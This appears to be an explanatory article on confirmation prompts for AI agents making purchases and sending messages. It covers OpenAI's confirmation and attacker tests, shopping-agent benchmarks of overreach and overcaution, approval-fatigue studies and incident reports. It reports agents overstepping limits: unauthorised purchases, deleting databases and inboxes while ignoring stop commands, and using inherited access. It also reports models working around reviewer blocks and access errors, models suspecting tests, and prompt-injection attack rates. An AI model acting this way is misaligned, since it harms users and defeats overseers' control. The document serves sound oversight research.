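The drop from 94% to 91% in 2025 is mostly not real. In July 2025 OpenAI gave scores of 92.1% for o3 Operator and 90.8% for the original Operator, both lower than it had first published. It also said ChatGPT agent's score of 91.0% was too low because many of the recorded failures were errors in the test. OpenAI introduced a new version of the test in March 2026, so scores from before and after that date are not comparable.

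Since then the scores have hardly changed. GPT-5.2 Thinking, an older model that OpenAI also ran through the new test, matched GPT-5.4 in all three columns. Training models to follow written policies apparently made the rules easier to change but didn't make the models ask more often. The models are consistently better at asking before payments and important messages than before other acts, where they miss about one confirmation in 16. OpenAI doesn't say what the other acts are or how many tasks the 2026 test has.

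OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra has no confirmation test in its chapter on model safety, which is where the GPT-5.6 card had it. Under alignment, OpenAI reports the harder workplace tests whose results for messages appear earlier. These are the rates of unauthorised transactions in the same tests:

| Model | Without a confirmation policy | With the policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
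| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

Sol had scored 98% on financial transactions two months earlier. The two results are compatible, because a model can correctly identify that purchases need approval and still mistakenly treat one as already approved. The workplace tasks seem designed to elicit that mistake.

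The written policy cut the older models' unauthorised transactions by more than 80%, but reduced their unauthorised messages much less. With the policy, Terra did almost as well as Astra on purchases. The policy probably helps more with purchases because they usually end at a button with a price beside it, whereas a message's need for approval can depend on its content.

An agent also has to accept a refusal. OpenAI tested what models do after Codex's automatic reviewer blocks an act. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol tried to get past the block in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying something similar, and Astra never did. When the obstacle was a warning in the work environment, such as an "access denied" error, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built both tests after it finished training Astra, so Astra can't have done better by practising on them.

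### Tests with an attacker

Other tests check whether someone other than the user can cause a purchase or message. OpenAI sent dots 50,000 simulated emails, of which 16,600 were attacks meant to make them reveal private information, forward mail or divert payments. None of the attacks succeeded, although the attacking model had access to the dots' confirmation policy. A second attacker refined single emails over 2,638 attempts and also failed.

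Attacks by the security company Gray Swan succeeded more often. Its benchmark of 1,810 attacks includes unauthorised payments, data theft and sabotage. Attackers given 15 attempts at a scenario succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover coding and other tool use, so they don't give a rate for payments alone.

PayBench, a 2026 payments benchmark by Conor Plunkett, checks agents against fixed rules on budgets, merchants and approvals, according to Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) in *Preference Is Not Permission*. Their own benchmark, from October 2026, addresses how far an agent should go when the user has delegated a purchase and no rule settles the case.

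### A ladder from recommending to buying

Shimizu and colleagues at ZOZO Research distinguish how well a product *p* fits a user *u*, written φ(*p*, *u*), from the furthest the agent may go without asking, written π(*p*, *e*, *u*), which also depends on the evidence *e*. For example, a pair of shoes may be exactly the shopper's style (high φ), but the page may not show whether they come in a wide fitting (low π).

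The agent can recommend an item, shortlist it, put it in the cart, go to checkout or purchase it, in increasing order of commitment. It can also look for more information, ask the user or stop. Shimizu and colleagues count putting an item in the cart, and any later step, as a commitment. That is stricter than necessary, since filling a cart costs the user nothing, but 97% of commitments in the main experiment reached the checkout or the purchase.

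Each model saw a short card describing the user's history and request, the product, how well it matched the user's taste, the return policy, how the price compared with the user's limit, and the stock. The researchers took the shoppers' concerns from real Amazon and Booking.com reviews and made up the rest. They started with an entirely favourable case and usually changed one thing at a time, so any change in the agent's choice came from that edit.

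They ran this on sixteen models from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. None came from Anthropic, and GPT-6 Astra wasn't among them.

### How the wording moved the stopping point

When the instructions asked only for a suggestion, the models made a recommendation without buying anything. In the main experiment, the instructions said that the user had delegated the purchase, didn't want messages unless truly necessary, and would consider the task unfinished if the agent only recommended something. Shimizu and colleagues also tried five versions of the user's standing instruction, from "buy only if certain, else ask" to "just buy the best match". The table shows how often the models held back from buying.

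| Problem with the purchase | Most cautious wording | Most permissive wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clothes, with missing or conflicting evidence on the user's main concern | 100% | 60% |
| Hotel room, with the same problem | 98% | 59% |
| Clothes on final sale | 92% | 17% |
| Non-refundable hotel room | 81% | 10% |

The models behaved differently when the evidence was weak. Under the most permissive wording, GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and most of the Gemini models still nearly always held back, but smaller models such as GPT-5-mini almost never did. Nearly every model went ahead with purchases that the user couldn't return.

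A price limit worked much better. When the item cost 20% more than the user's stated maximum, the models committed in only 0.4% of cases. Below the limit, price had little effect on their decisions, except under the cautious wordings. This supports stating a maximum price in the agent's instructions, though that wouldn't stop the agent from booking a non-refundable room that costs less.

In 60% of the commitments on weak evidence, the model had recorded that the evidence was missing or conflicting, so misreading the cards doesn't fully explain them. The models also committed 89% of the time when the card showed that the item was a poor match for the user's taste.

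### Where people draw the line

Fifteen people imagined themselves as the shopper and judged how far the agents should have gone, labelling 270 cases "don't buy", "confirm first" or "buy automatically". Even in the most favourable case, 37 of 63 labels were "confirm first" or "don't buy", mostly "confirm first".

The researchers define overreach as the average of max(0, *a* − *h*) and overcaution as the average of max(0, *h* − *a*), where *a* is the agent's level and *h* is the person's. An agent that buys when the person wanted it to ask first overreaches by one step. Under the most permissive wording, four models, including GPT-5-mini, overreached by more than 0.85 of a step on average. The models that overreached least were the most overcautious, by up to 0.61 of a step.

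Part of the problem is that, without further guidance, the models chose "confirm first" in only about 4% of cases, while people chose it about half the time. The models mostly either bought the item or declined.

The overreach figures need some care because all five wordings share the same human labels. Someone who writes "just buy the best match" has arguably authorised purchases that the labellers wanted to confirm. The main prompt also strongly encourages buying. But people do give shopping agents instructions like this, perhaps without thinking of final sales.

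Agreement among the labellers was also low, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The labellers came from the researchers' own network, and only one person, a researcher, labelled every case. Leaving out the two researchers who labelled cases didn't change the main results.

### A second model, and a personal line

Under the proposed remedy, a separate, cheaper model checks before each purchase whether the product information resolves the user's main concern. If it doesn't, the system asks the user instead of buying.

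When Shimizu and colleagues applied this check to the decisions they had recorded, it removed every commitment made on weak evidence for all sixteen models. Under the most permissive wording, it produced 181 questions, compared with 657 if the agent had asked about every purchase. It asked needlessly in only 2% of the cases with good evidence. But the researchers had planted the weak evidence themselves, which probably made it easy to spot. The check would also allow a final sale backed by good evidence.

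For the other layer, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's own labels. With 30 to 40 labels, it correctly predicted whether that person would allow an automatic purchase in a median of 79% of new cases (range 61% to 93%). In most comparisons, it beat the best combination of wording and AI model for that person.

What the model learned about clothes didn't carry over to hotels for the one person tested. Users would probably find it tiresome to label 30 clothing purchases and then 30 hotel rooms, though an agent might learn from their ordinary answers to its questions.

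Shimizu and colleagues also turned where each person drew the line into a short policy, with rules such as "confirm first when non-returnable", and added it to the agent's instructions. The share of unauthorised purchases that the agent made anyway fell for every model, by 35 percentage points on average. GPT-5.5's share fell from 51% to 17%, and Gemini-3.1-Pro had the lowest, at 11%. But the agents also failed to make 36% of the purchases that the person would have allowed, up from 15%. The policies came from the same cases the agents were then tested on, so the experiment tests whether a model can follow a personal policy, not whether the policy would suit the person's next purchase.

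### Do simulated shops predict real conduct?

Real product pages are much longer than the cards in the experiment. Shimizu and colleagues reran part of it on five models with the same facts buried in a wordy web page. The models still bought more often in the favourable case than on weak evidence, but the gap shrank from 65 percentage points to 57. A real shop also has pre-ticked boxes and saved payment cards, and the agent may reach the checkout after an hour of other work. Shimizu and colleagues recommend trusting the direction of their effects, not the exact rates.

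OpenAI's workplace tests were deliberately difficult, so 4.3% is probably higher than Astra's rate of unauthorised purchases in ordinary use.

Another problem is that models sometimes suspect they are being tested. In OpenAI's simulation of coding work, Astra voiced this suspicion in 8.83% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.56%. The rate was 0.75% in the real sessions on which the simulation was based, which came from several models. These suspicions may not distort comparisons between models much. When OpenAI dropped every task in which Astra, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-5.6 Sol voiced a suspicion, GPT-6 Sol still had about 37% fewer serious flags for misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 36% across all tasks. However, this check would miss any suspicions the models didn't write down.

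A better check is to compare a simulation with what happened after release. OpenAI has done this for prohibited content in ChatGPT by replaying past conversations and having GPT-5.5 write a new final reply. The rates of prohibited content in the replays typically differed from those after release by a factor of about 1.2. Purchases would be harder to replay, because the agent would need a copy of the shop with that day's prices and stock, and a checkout that didn't charge anyone.

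## Does asking the user for confirmation work?

In OpenAI's tests, recent models almost always ask before they make a payment. But even a request made at the right moment protects the user only if they notice that something is wrong. Each request also takes the user's time and attention, even when nothing is wrong.

### When a question is worth its cost

Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes one way to weigh these costs, used in LookOut, a program that worked alongside Microsoft's Outlook email software. LookOut estimated from the text of an email how likely the user was to want an appointment. It used that estimate to decide whether to do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in the details.

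Horvitz based the choice on expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the appointment, going ahead without asking has an expected utility of

*p* × *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, unwanted)

Similar calculations for asking and for doing nothing give two thresholds. LookOut did nothing if *p* was below the lower threshold, asked the user if it was between the two, and went ahead if it was above the upper one. The thresholds depend on circumstances. For example, an unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone concentrating on other work, so the upper threshold should be higher in that case.

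For an agent that is ready to buy or send something, the choice between going ahead and asking depends on four quantities:

- *q*, the chance that the user doesn't want the act
- *L*, the loss if it happens anyway
- *d*, the chance that the user catches the mistake when asked
- *c*, the cost of interrupting the user

Going ahead without asking costs *q* × *L* on average. Asking costs *c* every time, plus *q* × *L* × (1 − *d*) for the mistakes that the user misses. Asking is therefore cheaper when

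*q* × *L* × *d* > *c*

Horvitz's scheme includes *d* in the value of asking about something the user doesn't want, without giving it a separate symbol. This quantity mattered less for LookOut because the user could still edit or discard the appointment afterwards.

The table applies the rule to two acts. All the numbers are illustrations.

| | $30 grocery order | Email to 500 clients |
| --- | --- | --- |
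| Chance the act is unwanted (*q*) | 5% | 5% |
| Loss (*L*) | $30 | $5,000, or $10 per client |
| Cost of interrupting (*c*) | $0.50 | $2 |
| Value of asking an attentive user (*d* = 80%) | $1.20 | $200 |
| Value of asking a user who approves out of habit (*d* = 10%) | $0.15 | $25 |
| Lowest *d* at which asking pays | 33% | 0.8% |

Both questions are worth asking if the user is attentive. Once the user approves out of habit, the grocery question is no longer worth asking, but the order is no safer, since the agent is still wrong 5% of the time.

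Asking about the email passes the test even if the user is inattentive, but it no longer helps much. Mistakes the user misses now cost an average of $225 per email, up from $50. An agent that follows the rule would keep asking, but it would do better to find a check that works or to start by sending the email to 20 clients.

Horvitz counted only an outcome's value to the user. For a message, *L* should also include the recipients' time, or the agent will ask for confirmation too rarely.

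### How often people catch a bad request

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them. Much of the evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of its permission prompts (*How we built Claude Code auto mode*). By August the figure was 97% (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

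A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that *d* is low. If 97% of requests were harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of all requests. To measure *d*, someone has to insert a request that the user should refuse.

Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous permission prompt, using 1,053 paid professional testers who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through a coding session, the study replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. A second model that reviewed the same commands blocked 89%.

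Anthropic published these numbers to explain why it was making that second model the default. The testers also had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. People about to spend $400 of their own money probably look harder, and a price is easier to judge than a line of code, so 13.6% is likely too low for purchases. The decline over a session is more worrying, since there is no obvious reason only programmers would get tired of clicking.

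Salerno and colleagues asked software practitioners how they handle these requests. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, and the true ones may well be worse. But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

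Tired users also turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with all permission checks bypassed.

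### Better questions, and too many of them

The wording of a confirmation prompt has a large effect on *d*. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to review 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user has said that an auditor may see only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv, which looks fine unless the reviewer knows that the agent built it from the full invoices.

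| What the prompt showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the act | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

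The best prompt raised *d* from 45% to about 76% and took 17 seconds longer than the shortest one. For the $30 grocery order, the extra catches would be worth about 46 cents, which seems worth the 17 seconds. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising that information added a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from −3.8 to 19.7, so this gain may not be real. Participants were probably more alert than someone whose agent is usually right, because half the requests they saw were bad.

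Longer and more frequent prompts both use up the user's attention, so each question can make the user less careful with the next. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who catches every dangerous act for the first 25 questions, after which the catch rate falls by two percentage points per question, to a minimum of 20%. When the agent asked about every act, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it asked about 64% of acts.

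An attacker could get a malicious request approved by burying it among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, this attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions when the agent asked the user to confirm most of them. When the agent asked about roughly a quarter, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions.

No people took part, and the result follows directly from Turan's assumption about how reviewers tire. But it does show that *c* should include both the time it takes to answer a question and the attention that question takes away from later ones.

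### An experiment with rules set in advance

If people tire of answering questions, they could set rules beforehand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 4 and 5 August 2026 with US residents who don't work in software, 113 of whom remained after exclusions.

Everyone supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent handled email, a trip to the airport and some follow-up work. The agent attempted 18 acts. The tasks required 11 of them. The other seven, such as adding travel insurance or posting publicly that the user was away, went beyond what the user had asked for, and Yan calls them overreach.

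Participants in one group approved or refused every act. In the second group, a model had already allowed eight harmless acts and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. Participants in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. The five acts outside these categories ran automatically.

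| | Asked about every act | Model reviewed first | Own rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of questions | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Approved $12 insurance when asked | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Approved a $25 lounge pass when asked | 32% | 39% | 61% |
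| Approved the public post when asked | 21% | 30% | 48% |

People who wrote their own rules had the least protection. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who answered every question (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with model review, but that difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Rules didn't reliably save time either.

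The rules participants chose partly explain this. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. For spending money and for sending or publishing, 31 of 35 people chose "ask". This postponed the decision until they were asked, and participants personally approved 133 of the 148 acts of overreach that went ahead in this group.

It's less clear why they approved so many. People who strongly objected to an act could have chosen "never" and so not been asked about it, leaving more willing people to answer. But this can't explain the lounge pass's high approval rate. Even if all four people who chose a different rule for spending had refused the pass, 19 of 35 (54%) would have approved it, compared with 32% of those who answered every question. Perhaps people who had just set a rule felt they had already been careful, though Yan's data can't show that.

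Approving overreach isn't always a mistake, because a traveller might be glad of the lounge pass. But Yan had asked participants about some of the acts beforehand. In 56 cases, a participant was later asked to approve an act they had said "never" to, and in 24 of those they approved it.

The "never" rules also blocked 11 acts that the day's tasks required. A category like "spend money" covers both the airport ride the user asked for and the insurance they didn't. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as one that lets the agent message a particular person but makes it ask before messaging anyone else. But broad categories are only part of the problem, because just 10 of 35 people chose "never" for the private-information category, where every act was overreach.

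The experiment took about 11 minutes and no real money was at stake, so it is weak evidence about habits that form over months. Yan also assigned the last recruits only to the group that wrote its own rules. Among the 94 people recruited before then, the gap between that group and the group that answered every question was 25 points, but only 16 of the 94 had written rules. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so satisfaction surveys are a poor test of a permission system.

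### When control returns too late

Even an attentive user can't prevent a mistake the agent has already made. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 reported incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection into 12 kinds of failure. In 60 of the incidents, someone could see the problem but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect. The agent was working largely on its own in 54 of those 60.

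In one incident, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. In another, a financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records after a request that looked like routine administration. The export required no approval, and the system logged it only after the data had left.

In a further 42 incidents, people tried to stop the system or take over and couldn't. A director of alignment at Meta had told her agent to confirm with her before acting, but it began deleting her Gmail inbox and ignored her repeated commands to stop. By the time she got to her computer and ended the program, more than 200 emails were gone. Her original instruction and her commands to stop could work only if the model obeyed them, whereas a pause in the harness wouldn't have depended on the model's obedience.

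An agent's access permissions can also let it skip an approval step. Amazon's Kiro coding agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it make production changes without the usual approval by two people. It then took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

Some mistakes can't be repaired even if the user notices at once. One agent was testing what it could do with a booking system and removed another member from a waiting list. When asked to undo this, it couldn't give the person their place back.

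These counts come from public reports, so we can't calculate a rate from them, and many of the low-autonomy cases involve chatbots that could do little that was irreversible. The incidents are more useful for working out when the check should happen. A confirmation that appears after the payment has gone through or the email has been sent has a *d* of zero, however well designed it is.

### What the alternatives give up

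A spending limit reduces *L* without the agent having to ask the user anything, but the agent can still buy the wrong item for less than the limit, and the limit doesn't apply to messages.

Approving a whole plan replaces many small questions with one larger one. In the manual mode of Claude's older browser panel, the user approves a list of websites and an approach, and Claude must ask before departing from them, according to Anthropic. People seem to take plans more seriously than single prompts. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. Some users who reject a plan presumably just want a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they catch.

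The agent also makes its plan before it has found the final price or written the email. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) extends Horvitz's approach to tasks with many steps, where an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Its model places checks to minimise the total time spent confirming, finding errors, correcting them and redoing the work. In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred these checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time.

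That is good evidence for checking the choice of hotel before the agent fills in three pages of forms. It doesn't settle what to do at the payment page, because the model assumes the agent can redo a step that went wrong, and the user can't simply redo a non-refundable booking.

Under approval by exception, the agent goes ahead unless the user objects. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites findings from Anthropic that experienced users approve more acts automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. These users still supervise their agents, but they can stop an act only if they are watching at the right time and the act is slow enough to interrupt. Delaying an email gives the user time to stop it, but the user whose database disappeared in nine seconds had too little time to step in.

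Of these alternatives, only a second model can review every action without getting tired. Anthropic's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to win approval. In March, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't permitted the agent to overwrite the project's history. Permission to email clients could easily be misread in the same way. "Let the clients know about the new prices" might mean all 500 of them today, or the 30 whose contracts are up for renewal.

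| Alternative | $30 grocery order | Email to 500 clients | What it gives up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spending limit | A $40 cap keeps the loss small | No effect, since sending is free | Any check on what the agent chooses or writes |
| Approval of a plan | Can catch the wrong shop | Can catch the wrong recipients, if the plan names them | A look at the final price or wording |
| Approval by exception | Works if the shop allows cancellations | Works while the message is waiting to go out | Protection when the user is busy or asleep |
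| Second model | Can notice an item that isn't on the list | Can notice a confidential attachment | The user's own knowledge, such as a price promised by phone |

These methods can work together. For example, a second model can narrow down which actions the user needs to see, and a spending limit can cap the loss from anything the model misses.

### How many questions to keep

The case for fewer prompts is strong for coding agents. People catch few dangerous commands, catch fewer as the session goes on, and often switch the prompts off. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, but automatic review also did better in the test with paid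 testers.

A careless approval can also leave a user worse off than no question at all, because it makes the purchase harder to dispute.

Purchases and messages are a small share of what most agents do, so an agent can ask the user to confirm them without asking very often. Most people can understand a price or a list of recipients. The user may also know things that no reviewer can see, such as that a client is in mourning or that a cheaper monitor is already on its way.

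Yan's results give some support for keeping confirmation questions. People who had to answer every question refused about two-thirds of the unrequested purchases and four-fifths of the public posts, far better than Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands. But they answered only 18 questions, and nobody has shown that they would still read the questions after six months.

Anthropic has argued for automatic review more strongly than most, but it doesn't recommend it for everything. It calls the method "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", which is consistent with its advice to browser users about money and messages. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who uses automatic review for all his coding. But when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him, Kai checks each review himself because the work affects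 other teams.

The argument for asking is weakest where purchases or messages are the agent's main job. Someone who buys three things a week through an agent can read three confirmation screens, but someone whose agent answers 60 emails a day would soon have the same problem as Claude Code's users and approve replies without reading them. If the agent sent routine replies without asking, the user could save their attention for the messages that need it. For the email to 500 clients, one confirmation request showing the number of recipients and the full text would be more useful than 60 requests about meeting times.
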